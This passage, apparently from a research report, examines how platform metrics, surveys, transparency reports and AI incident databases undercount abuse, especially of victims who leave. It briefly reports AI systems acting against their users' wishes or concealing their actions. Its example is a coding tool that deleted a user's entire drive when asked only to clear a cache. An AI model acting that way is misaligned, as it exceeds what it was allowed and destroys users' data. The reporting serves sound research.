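| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content | Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta attributes the fall in nudity to large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, and the rise in violent content to "real world events". That rise of 0.05 percentage points is a relative increase of about a third on Facebook and a half on Instagram.

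Meta also reports enforcement precision, the share of its removals that were correct, which averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision reflects how often Meta wrongly removes lawful or harmless posts, which harms the people who wrote them. It does not measure abuse that Meta left up.

The titles of these two Meta reports can be confusing because each names the half-year after the one these figures cover. *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026) contains the figures for the first half of 2026, and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) contains those for the second half of 2025.

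### Bullying that only the target would recognise

According to Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, the company's prevalence figure for bullying captures only content that reviewers can judge without a deeper understanding of context or meaning. An obscene insult counts. But if a man whom a woman has blocked opens a new account and comments "see you on Thursday" under a picture of her office, a reviewer who doesn't know their history would see nothing wrong.

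Meta's limit on what it counts is understandable, because a reviewer looking at a sampled view can't interview the people involved, and guessing would make the figure erratic. But stalkers and former partners can frighten someone with messages that look harmless to a stranger, and their targets are among those with the most reason to leave. The measure would miss much of this abuse while the target was on the platform, and all of it after she left.

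### When the measuring changes

Reported prevalence can also change because reviewers label the sample differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported higher prevalence of nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. Meta said this was largely because it had improved reviewers' training and workflows. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a similar explanation for an earlier increase.

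In the last quarter of 2025, the same changes raised measured nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. If training explains the whole increase, the old figure missed about a third of the views that were violating by the new standard. That error is as large as the fall in nudity on Facebook that Meta reported as an achievement six months later. A company that wanted to compare periods properly would have its better-trained reviewers relabel some of the old sample and publish both results.

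Meta announced in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The reason is partly cost. To estimate a prevalence of 0.07% to within 0.005 percentage points with 95% confidence, a company would need to label a simple random sample of about a million views.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a 2026 paper from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, describes a cheaper method. Each day, software samples views, deliberately choosing more of those that look risky or that reached many people. A language model labels them, and staff check it against a set of examples with known answers. The calculation then gives each sampled view a weight that undoes the uneven selection. Suppose 1% of views look risky, and the model finds violations in 6% of those and in 0.01% of the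 rest. Prevalence is then

$$0.01\times 0.06 + 0.99\times 0.0001 \approx 0.0007$$

or 0.07%. If the labels are right, this is as unbiased as a random sample and needs far fewer of them.

But the labels may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. If the same kind of model both removes abuse and measures what remains, a threat in slang it can't interpret stays up and is also counted as harmless in the sample. Human reviewers who share a blind spot can make both mistakes too, though a company can more easily hire somebody who knows the slang. Meta reported a fall in nudity on Facebook in the first report due to reflect AI measurement, and it also credits AI enforcement for the fall. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a change in labelling.

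### The proactive rate rises when people stop reporting

Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines the rate as the number of pieces of content Meta found and acted on before anyone reported them, divided by all the content it acted on. Suppose Meta removes 900 abusive items that its software found and another 100 that the software missed but users reported. The rate is 900 in 1,000, or 90%. If user reports lead to only 50 removals instead of 100, the rate rises to 900 in 950, or about 95%, although the software is no better and 50 more abusive items have stayed up. If every user stopped reporting, the rate would be 100%.

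The effect is larger where Meta depends more on its users. At the end of 2021, the proactive rate for bullying on Facebook was 58.8%, so users were the first to report about 3.4 million of the 8.2 million items Meta acted on. Losing half of those reports would have raised the rate to 74%. In other categories, the rate may be high partly because victims cannot complain. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them proactively. Meta's software recognises this material well, but children also seldom report what has happened to them.

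Meta acknowledges much of this. It warns that the proactive rate may fall if user reporting improves, and that the rate leaves out violations Meta never detected. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Guy Rosen, then in charge of integrity at Facebook, called prevalence the most important measure because the proactive rate doesn't show what the company is missing.

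Changes in how a platform counts reports can also change its proactive rate. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records that, until the third quarter of 2023, the company counted a report about a post as a report about the comments beneath it too. Meta then began to count a comment as reported only if somebody had reported it directly, and the proactive rate rose for several kinds of violation.

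In January 2025 Meta scaled back automated searches for less severe violations and relied more on user reports. Social Media Today noted that by the third quarter Meta's proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20%. That figure was informative because it fell when Meta did less. But the new approach makes departures more damaging, since the people who leave are also the people who would have reported the abuse. This is made worse by the tendency, observed by Hirschman, for the most energetic complainers to leave first. Prevalence could then fall because there were fewer targets to abuse, or rise because Meta left up more abuse for everyone else to see.

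### What Instagram found when it asked its users

In the summer of 2021, Instagram surveyed people about their experiences instead of sampling what they saw. Slides by Instagram (2024), made public through litigation against Meta, describe the survey as a way to track users' bad experiences every half-year. It was called BEEF, after the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, a list of problems that staff had compiled from all user feedback channels. An existing survey covered only experiences that broke Instagram's rules, and BEEF was meant to cover other bad experiences as well.

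From 27 June to 8 July 2021, Instagram surveyed people about 22 issues, asking each person about five. Of those who replied, 51.6% had experienced at least one in the previous seven days. If that figure counts only the five issues each person was asked about, the share who had experienced any of the 22 was higher.

Over the same summer, Meta's published prevalence of bullying on Instagram was 0.05–0.06%. The two figures are compatible because BEEF covered many things besides bullying, some of which broke no rule, and counted people over a week instead of single views. Suppose a user sees 1,000 pieces of content in a week. At a prevalence of 0.055%, with bullying spread evenly, about 42% of users would see some of it within the week. If it fell entirely on one user in a hundred, more than 5% of what those users saw would be bullying. A view-based figure is the same in both cases, so it can't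 distinguish a platform that is mildly unpleasant for many people from one that is unbearable for a few.

BEEF also measured whether bad experiences discouraged people from posting. For every issue, at least 22.6% of those affected said it had discouraged them at least somewhat. If 22.6% also held for everyone who had any of the bad experiences, about 12% of Instagram's users felt discouraged from posting by something that happened in a single week. However, this is a weak test because it counts people who were only somewhat discouraged.

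Among users aged 13 to 15, boys unexpectedly reported more bullying than girls did. Duggan's American survey, which reached people whether or not they used a particular platform, also found slightly more harassment among men than women. This is a reason to take the boys' answers at face value unless someone finds evidence that bullied girls had already left or hidden their accounts. The survey covered adults, however, so it doesn't settle the question for teenagers.

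Like prevalence, BEEF covered only people who were still using Instagram. Its short recall period limits this problem, because few people would be hurt, close their account and miss the questionnaire within a week. By the odds rule, the rate for that week should be nearly right for the people on Instagram when it began. The rate would still leave out everyone who had quit in earlier years, which matters most if abusers keep picking the same targets.

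Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to work with Instagram's well-being team, tried to get the company to act on these findings. In *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences*, Bejar (2021) told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, of "a critical gap" between how the company approached harm and how users experienced it. In documents for the US Senate, Bejar (2023) said that Instagram had given his team more resources but had not adopted all of its recommendations for regular measurement, reporting and goal-setting.

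The Wall Street Journal reported in *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) that managers who had built careers on improving prevalence were not receptive. Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed this, calling it absurd to suggest that user surveys and prevalence were in conflict and saying, "We take actions based on both". He also objected that the survey had not precisely defined unwanted advances.

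Meta's argument has some merit, because prevalence doesn't depend on who chooses to answer a survey, and reviewers all apply the same written rule while respondents each apply their own. But a survey can detect harm that no rule forbids or that only the target would recognise, so a company ought to use both. Meta has published prevalence for years, but outsiders learned what the BEEF survey had found from a whistleblower and a court file. Checking whether the two measures move together would require repeating the survey and publishing its results on the same schedule as prevalence.

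### Abuse of American lawmakers

*Safety Off*, published on 9 June 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, is the strongest outside challenge to Meta's figures since the changes of January 2025. It analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, 50 from each party, in the six months before and after the changes. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, had justified the changes by saying that Meta was over-enforcing its rules and "limiting legitimate political debate" (WIRED, *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules*, 2026).

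Abusive comments rose from about 24,000 to 78,000, according to ASIS (2026), an association of security professionals. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled. Lawmakers of both parties received more threats, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). The increase is more notable because the earlier six months included the 2024 election, when one might expect abuse of politicians to peak.

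CCDH found the abuse with AI classifiers that were about 79% accurate, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. This probably means that about 79% of the comments they flagged were abusive. If it meant that they judged 79% of all 8 million comments correctly, they would have made about 1.7 million errors. They flagged only about 102,000 comments, so well over a million of those errors would have to be abusive comments they missed, which is implausible. If 79% of the flags were right, around 21,000 were wrong. Even if all the wrong ones fell in the later period, abuse would still have more than doubled.

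A bigger uncertainty is how much more people were commenting. Ynetnews reports that the researchers pointed to greater exposure to political content as well as looser rules. If greater exposure doubled the number of comments on lawmakers' posts, a 3.25-fold rise in abusive comments would mean that the share of comments that were abusive rose about 1.6-fold. That share is the better measure of whether moderation got worse, but lawmakers would still have received all 78,000 abusive comments, so the count better reflects what they went through.

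Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not rise in 2025, according to the news aggregator Particle's *Meta Moderation Rollback Linked to Surge in Threats Against U.S. Lawmakers*. Both claims could be true, most obviously because of scale. CCDH found 54,000 more abusive comments in the later period. Suppose each had 1,000 views, for a total of 54 million. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, so a trillion views in six months would be a very low guess. Even then, the extra abuse would add only about 0.005 percentage points to prevalence, and Meta rounds its published figures to the nearest 0.01. Threats against 100 politicians could quadruple, or rise tenfold, without visibly changing a worldwide average.

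The two also measure different things. Meta counts hateful conduct separately from threats and bullying, and its figure for bullying on Facebook did rise in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta had also rewritten its hate speech rules, allowing some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, so views of those posts no longer count as violating. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, argues that the 2025 figures are therefore not directly comparable with earlier ones and may downplay how much harmful content users see.

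Meta's removal figures fell steeply at the same time. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports on testimony that Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, gave to an Australian royal commission in July 2026. Meta acted on 5.8 million items of hate speech on Facebook in the last three months of 2024, and on 1.2 million items of hateful conduct between July and September 2025, a fall of 79%. Asked for a plausible explanation, Good said he did not know and did not want to speculate. He agreed that some content might stay up because nobody reports it, but said Meta was monitoring this carefully. A fall in removals could reflect less hate, narrower rules or less searching for violations. Meta changed both its rules and how it searches, so these numbers alone are not evidence that hate declined.

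CCDH could compare the same targets before and after Meta's decision because members of Congress need to reach their constituents and can't abandon Facebook as easily as private individuals can. The 100 lawmakers are far from typical users, and comparing the six months on either side of one date can't prove that the decision caused the increase. But for the narrow question of whether these people received more abuse, a fixed group of targets is much better evidence than prevalence, which is a global share of views.

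### Reports under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest services to publish transparency reports twice a year. These used to be hard to compare because each company chose its own layout, so the European Commission adopted common templates, which platforms had to use for data from July 2025 onwards. The table lists the main things the templates count and the expected effect on each if people who had suffered abuse quietly left.

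| What the reports count | Likely effect of quiet departures |
|---|---|
| Orders from national authorities to remove content or disclose information about users | Little change |
| Notices of illegal content, including those from trusted flaggers (approved expert organisations whose notices take priority) | Fall |
| Content the platform restricted on its own initiative | Fall, with less abuse to find |
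| Complaints about moderation decisions | Fall |
| Accounts that the platform suspended for misuse | Little change, or a fall |
| Average monthly users in each EU country | Fall, unless newcomers replace them |

The reports also include error rates for automated moderation and the number of human moderators for each language. These figures help readers judge whether a company is trying to moderate well. A company with no moderators who read Maltese is unlikely to understand threats written in it.

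Nothing in the templates would reveal that people had left. The count of monthly users comes closest, but it gives only the total in each country, not broken down by sex or by what users had experienced. The templates count accounts that the company suspended, but not accounts that their owners closed. The most useful addition would be the number of accounts closed by their owners, split by whether the owner had recently reported abuse or received content that the platform later removed. Comparing this with the same split for accounts that stayed open would give a direct estimate of relative retention.

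Unlike user surveys, the notices can include people who have left a platform, because the law lets any person or organisation report illegal content, with or without an account. A woman who has left Instagram can still report a fake image of herself, but she has to identify where it is, which is difficult if she can no longer see the posts. The templates also don't distinguish her notice from a user's, so the totals don't show how many notices came from people outside the platform.

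Complaint figures also depend on how hard it is to complain. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram used "dark patterns", or deceptive designs, in their tools for reporting illegal content. It judged that such practices "can be confusing and dissuading" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users*). On 30 November 2026 the Commission announced that Meta's promises to fix this were now legally binding and that Meta had four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

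Under the new arrangements, users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). They will be able to choose from common categories instead of supplying a legal explanation. Meta will also remove language that the Commission called emotionally manipulative, including messages suggesting that people consult a lawyer before reporting.

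User reports will probably rise in 2027 as a result, and Meta's figures may look worse even though its users are better off. In the earlier example, if easier reporting doubled the number of items Meta removed because of user reports, the proactive rate would drop from 90% to 82%, but Meta would remove 100 more abusive items. A journalist comparing the two years might well write that Meta's detection had worsened.

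## What do AI incident databases miss?

An incident database can include people whom platform surveys and transparency reports leave out, since nobody needs an account to appear in a news story or a lawsuit. But a case enters the database only after somebody makes it public, and people who withdraw after being hurt often try to avoid attention.

### How the databases find their cases

Recent studies draw mainly on three databases. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. Its editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) traces the AIID's design to the CVE programme, a public catalogue of security flaws in software.

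Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents. The database's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people reads.

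The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in the news. According to the OECD, a news platform scans 150,000 sources, collects over a million articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. The software processes the news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a month after the others may become a separate incident. The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that the monitor probably covers only a subset of the world's incidents, and says it is developing a way for people to submit cases.

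At the third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), people select the cases, as they do at the AIID. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged duplicates across all three databases, leaving 9,001 incidents since 2016, 6,129 of them from the OECD's monitor. All three databases rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*.

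### Six steps to inclusion

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a six-step funnel that filters out some cases at each step. It might filter out, for example, the case of a woman who closed her X account after strangers used a chatbot to make sexual images of her.

The first step, detection, requires somebody who can notice the harm. While she had an account, the images turned up in her replies. Now she will probably learn of new ones only if a friend tells her.

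Attribution means recognising that AI was responsible. On X, a woman might have seen the request that a stranger typed to the chatbot for an image of her. A copy of the image that appears on another site months later doesn't show that request, so she could take it for the work of somebody with a photo editor.

Recording an incident requires evidence that survives. A harmed person who closes their account may lose the notifications and messages that showed what happened, unless they took screenshots first.

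The record then has to reach someone who will report it, a step Mengesha and colleagues call disclosure and reporting. A journalist will usually want to speak to the person harmed, and a lawsuit may put her name on the public record. If she left the platform to escape strangers' attention, she has good reason to avoid both.

Capture means that the database picks up the report. This depends mainly on which outlet ran the story and in which language, so her withdrawal makes little difference by this point. She could submit the case to the AIID herself, but only if she knew the database existed.

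Finally, the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Her case would fit. But if another woman deletes her photographs because she fears the same treatment, she has suffered a chilling effect without any event that the AIID could record. The OECD's monitor could at most list a hazard.

The table follows 100,000 victims who stayed and 100,000 who withdrew. The pass rates are invented, and each applies only to cases that got through the previous steps.

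| Step | Pass rate if the victim stayed | Cases remaining | Pass rate if the victim withdrew | Cases remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 80,000 | 50% | 50,000 |
| Attribution | 50% | 40,000 | 40% | 20,000 |
| Recording | 60% | 24,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 10% | 2,400 | 5% | 300 |
| Capture | 10% | 240 | 10% | 30 |
| Scope | 90% | 216 | 90% | 27 |

At every step, a case from a victim who withdrew is at least half as likely to get through as a case from one who stayed. But the differences multiply, so the database ends up with eight times as many cases from victims who stayed.

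Real differences could be much smaller, or even reversed, because the victims with the most reason to withdraw often have the most newsworthy stories. Ashley Suarez, the model who deleted her accounts after a face-swap, reached the press, but by then she had returned to social media.

### Whose cases get through

Mengesha and colleagues list several biases along the funnel, including the visibility of the harm, language, the story's news value and "victim voice". They neither define nor measure victim voice, but it evidently means how able and willing a victim is to speak out.

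They consider sudden, dramatic incidents that are clearly due to AI the most likely to be included in incident databases. The victims tend to be vocal, well-resourced English speakers. One of their examples is an American chatbot whose shocking reply spreads on social media until the company has to issue a statement. Cases of algorithmic bias that people pursue in court and harms found by academic surveys have a moderate chance. Slow, diffuse harms to marginalised people are the least likely to be included. For example, a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country might penalise everyone in certain postcodes until the lender replaced it, while no applicant could afford to sue and no journalist noticed.

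Children's own accounts are even rarer in AI incident databases. None of the 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* came from a child's own account, and the OECD's monitor supplied 86% of them. The researchers coded 316 incidents as sexualisation and 131 as sexual exploitation, together a third of the total, but only 79 as addiction or compulsive use. They warn that this ranking reflects what reaches the public, because dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and rarely produces a reportable event.

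The researchers' codebook also had categories for desensitisation and for stigmatising a child, but they put no incidents in either, partly because they gave each incident only one code for the harm to the child. The empty categories are not evidence that AI systems hardly ever stigmatise children. They also did not code who first reported each incident, so they can't tell how many would have stayed hidden without investigative journalists.

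### A handful of cases and four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues work through the example of chatbots that respond badly to American users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and show how far database counts can be from other estimates.

A language-model search of the AIID found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries were suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests in which a chatbot gave dangerous replies, and three were general stories about many people. The OECD's monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories left one suicide in 2024 and three cases, involving four people, in 2025.

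They also extrapolated from figures published by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and estimated that about 2.4 million conversations fitted the description in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025.

The databases and the estimate count different events, so dividing one number by the other doesn't show that the databases miss 99.999% of cases. The databases mostly record people who died or were injured, whereas the estimate covers every conversation in which the chatbot responded badly, whatever the user did afterwards. One person could have dozens of such conversations, and most users who receive a bad reply probably don't harm themselves. If one conversation in 10,000 preceded a serious injury or death, there would have been 400 such cases in 2025, and the AIID's six would be 1.5% of them. Nobody knows the true proportion, so the share of cases the databases capture is also unknown.

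The comparison does show that the databases contain almost nothing about bad replies that didn't end in a tragedy. Someone who received a cruel answer, closed the app and never mentioned it had no reason to contact a journalist. OpenAI's figures could include that person, because they came from conversations of people active in a given week, including those who later quit.

One of the AIID's general entries for 2025 drew on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. That entry and another about harmful chatbot personas raised the language model's count of harms from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The count included people who had told nobody, because a company had published a statistic about them. But users can show signs of suicidal thoughts without having been hurt by a chatbot, so the total isn't a count of AI harms.

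### Could company filings or public posts fill the gap?

Few laws require companies to report AI incidents publicly, but a company listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that could affect it financially. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the filings the companies involved made before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

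Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver-assistance software, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm tends to appear in filings when somebody can penalize the company for it, by suing, complaining to a regulator or ceasing to use the service. One person who quietly closes an account has no visible effect on Alphabet's revenue. Similarly, when a deepfake advertisement on Facebook cheats somebody out of their savings, the platform rarely bears the loss. Companies had never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 42% of fraud incidents.

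Allmendinger and colleagues started with incidents already in the databases, so their study can't reveal harms missing from both the databases and the filings. They acknowledge that these sources omit unreported cases and overrepresent large English-speaking companies. Their sample also excludes companies that aren't publicly traded, although OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

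Another approach is to search social media posts instead of news reports. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases in which an AI system had acted against its user's wishes or concealed what it was doing. They collected 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026, used language models to pick out those with convincing screenshots or transcripts, and removed duplicates, which left 698 incidents. In one, a coding tool that was supposed to clear a cache deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. The AIID contained only a small fraction of the 698, which suggests that news-based databases also miss many harms that victims are willing to discuss publicly.

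Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that their method can only find people who have X accounts and want to post. It favours technically skilled users and excludes employees who can't share transcripts because of confidentiality rules. Relying on X posts probably matters less for deleted files than it would for abuse, because a programmer whose files were deleted has no particular reason to leave X. If researchers used the same method to count sexual images made with Grok, X's own chatbot, they could miss victims who had left X because of the images.

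### Does a steady bias cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues' main defence of imperfect data is that trends are more reliable than totals. If a database always contains one case in a thousand, its count is far too low, but a doubling of harm still doubles the count. In symbols, let $H$ be the true number of harms in a period, $c$ the share that reaches the database and $R$ the number recorded. Then

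$$\frac{R_2}{R_1}=\frac{c_2}{c_1}\times\frac{H_2}{H_1}$$

If $c$ is the same in both periods, it cancels and the recorded trend equals the true one. The argument is correct on its own terms, and Mengesha and colleagues state the condition that the bias must be stable. But withdrawal can break this condition even if nothing else about the funnel changes. If a share $w$ of victims withdraw, then

$$c=(1-w)\,c_S+w\,c_W$$

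where $c_S$ and $c_W$ are the shares of cases that get through when victims stay and when they withdraw. In the table above, these are 216 and 27 per 100,000. Suppose that $w$ rises from 30% to 45%, which were the shares of women journalists who told surveys in 2020 and 2025 that they censored themselves on social media. The overall share of cases that reach the database then falls from about 159 to 131 per 100,000. If the true number of harms stayed the same, the database would show an 18% fall. If it rose by a fifth, the database would still show a slight fall.

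The surveys weren't random samples, and self-censorship is milder than the withdrawal in the table, so the size of this effect is only illustrative. But whatever the exact numbers, growing withdrawal will make the trend look better than it is, as long as victims who withdraw are less likely to have their cases recorded in the database.

News coverage isn't steady either. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage, while others declined or came and went. A theme's share can change because the harm has become more or less common or because editors have lost interest, and article counts can't distinguish between these causes. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe two opposing effects on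 the AIID. Public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. Trout and colleagues suspect the second effect is much larger.

Withdrawal is less likely to explain a large trend than a small one. Trout and colleagues combined the AIID's figures with company disclosures and lawsuits, and found that incidents grew by about 100% a year between 2023 and 2025, while use of AI grew by about 350%. The ratio of incidents to use fell to about a fifth of its 2023 level. If the true ratio had not changed, the share of incidents that these sources recorded would have had to drop about fivefold in two years. Withdrawal alone is very unlikely to have caused that, since it produced a drop of 18% in the example above. Removing any single data source left the ratio between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level, although this test can't detect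 a bias that all the sources share.

Smaller trends are much less reliable. In the self-harm example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of conversations in which users sought support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, while bad responses rose only 1.7-fold. They concluded that the risk per conversation had fallen by more than two fifths. But the number of individual cases in the databases tripled, from two to six in the AIID and from one to three in the OECD's monitor, so someone relying on those cases would conclude that the risk per conversation hadn't changed. With so few cases, one extra lawsuit could change the result, and growing press interest in chatbot suicides might explain the whole difference between the two conclusions.

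Researchers can sometimes check whether reporting habits have changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold during their study, from 65 to 319. The number of posts their software flagged as possibly relevant rose only 1.7-fold, so greater interest in the subject probably doesn't account for all the increase. They caution that wider use of AI agents and better evidence in people's posts might explain it. This check can't correct for people who have left X, because they add to neither number.

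### What the databases are good for

The stated purpose of the AI Incident Database is to help researchers and developers avoid repeating bad outcomes, which doesn't require a representative sample. In 2025, a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A school considering such a system can learn from this one case that a person should check each alert before anyone calls the police. Knowing how often these false alarms happen would also help the school decide whether to buy the system at all.

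The databases also include victims who never used the product, such as the girls in Almendralejo, Spain, whose classmates used an app to create nude images of them from ordinary photographs. They include people who have died, too. Both of the AIID's self-harm cases from 2024 are on record because others spoke publicly about them.

Incident databases can also set a lower bound on harms, because the true number can't be smaller than the number of real cases on record. The records need cleaning before they can be counted. The OECD monitor's 77 matches for 2025 came down to three cases, and by its own account the AI Incident Database does not independently adjudicate every factual claim in its sources. Databases draw on much of the same news, so combining them raises the bound less than one might hope. The shared sources also complicate attempts to estimate unseen cases from the overlap between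 lists.

Incident counts are a lower bound, so they can prove that a harm exists but can't rule one out. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. When most of the people harmed withdraw, giving no estimate will often be the honest choice until somebody looks for them.

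## Can statistical correction recover the people who left?

Looking for former users takes time and money, so analysts usually start by trying to correct the data they have. The 2,000-person platform described earlier is a useful test of their methods because its true abuse rate is known. Abusers targeted 250 of its users in six months, or 12.5%. Half of the abused users and a tenth of the others then left, and a survey of the 1,700 who stayed found 125 victims, or 7.4%. The analyst knows that 300 people left, but not that 125 of them were victims.

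### Restoring the original mix of users

The simplest correction is to weight the answers so that the stayers have the same mix of women and men as the original users. Women were half of the platform at the start but only 820 of the 1,700 stayers, so the analyst counts each woman's answer 1.22 times (1,000/820) and each man's 1.14 times (1,000/880). Among the stayers, 12.2% of women and 2.8% of men reported abuse. Averaging these gives 7.5%, barely closer to 12.5%.

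Weighting barely helps because it makes up for the women who left by counting the women who stayed more heavily. Of the 180 women who left, 100 (56%) were victims, but weighting them this way implies that only 12.2% were, the rate among the women who stayed. The same thing happens with the men.

Weighting by more characteristics would work only if victims and non-victims who shared those characteristics were equally likely to leave, a condition called "missing at random". Bethlehem (2009) warns in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, a Statistics Netherlands paper, that characteristics that meet this condition are not often available.

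Before the 2006 Dutch election, three polling firms questioned panels of internet users and weighted the answers. Their forecasts on the day before the vote were wrong by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 parliamentary seats per party. One firm gave the Socialist Party 32 seats, and it won 25. Statistics Netherlands interviewed a random sample of 2,600 people face to face in the weeks before the election, and its forecast was wrong by an average of 0.4 seats per party.

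### Inverse probability weighting

A more ambitious method gives each stayer a weight based on their own chance of staying. If people like Anna had a one in four chance of staying, then Anna stands for four people, herself and three who left. Let $\pi(X_i)$ be the chance that a person with characteristics $X_i$ stays, and $Y_i$ be 1 if that person suffered abuse and 0 if not. The estimated harm rate is

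$$\hat{p}=\frac{\sum_{\text{stayers}} Y_i/\pi(X_i)}{\sum_{\text{stayers}} 1/\pi(X_i)}$$

On the hypothetical platform, abused users had a 50% chance of staying and the others 90%, so each abused stayer counts twice and each other stayer 1.11 times. The weighted total is 250 victims among 2,000 people, which is correct. But calculating these weights requires knowing how many of the leavers were victims. Analysts instead have to estimate $\pi$ from what the platform recorded about all users before any left, usually with a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. If the platform recorded only sex, the estimate is 7.5% again.

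The method relies on two conditions. One is that the records include whatever makes harmed people more likely to leave. Suppose the platform's software flagged anyone who received a message that looked abusive. If it flagged 200 of the 250 victims and nobody else, weighting by the flag would give 11.4%, which corrects most of the error. If it also flagged 140 people who had only been joking with friends, the estimate would drop to 8.9%. Victims would make up 88% of the flagged users who left but only 44% of those who stayed, because most of the people who had been joking stayed, and the method applies the 44% to both groups. Even a fairly good abuse detector corrects less than a third of the error here.

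The other condition is that nobody is certain to leave. If strangers publish the home addresses of 40 users and all 40 close their accounts, no remaining user has been through the same thing, so the analyst has nobody whose answer could be counted more heavily. If one of the 40 stayed, that person would count 40 times, and the estimate would rise or fall by two percentage points depending on their answer.

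Pinterest's method for measuring prevalence uses the same kind of weight. The weights work well there because Pinterest's software sets each view's chance of entering the sample. People's chances of leaving a platform are unknown, and usually only the platform has the records to estimate them. An outside researcher can calculate cruder weights from published totals, such as the number of users by sex and age. *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity* (Bethlehem, 2012) shows how to estimate people's chances of responding from such weights, without individual data on those who didn't respond. But this can't reveal a cause of leaving that the totals omit.

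### What determines the size of the error

If everyone who is still on the list replies, the error depends on only two quantities, as Bethlehem showed for people without internet access. For a platform, it is

$$\text{error}=\text{share who left}\times(\text{rate among stayers}-\text{rate among leavers})$$

In the example, 15% of users left, and the harm rate was 7.4% among stayers and 41.7% among leavers. The error is 0.15 × (7.4 − 41.7), or about −5.1 percentage points. Bethlehem noted that the share of people without internet access was shrinking, but that those still offline might differ more and more from everyone else. Similarly, a platform that loses fewer people each year could still have a large error if those who leave are increasingly the ones abusers have hurt most.

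When people have different chances of responding, rather than simply being on the list or off it, survey statisticians use the nonresponse bias formula, which is the earlier covariance formula for departures written with a correlation:

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{r_{\pi Y}\,S_\pi\,S_Y}{\bar{\pi}}$$

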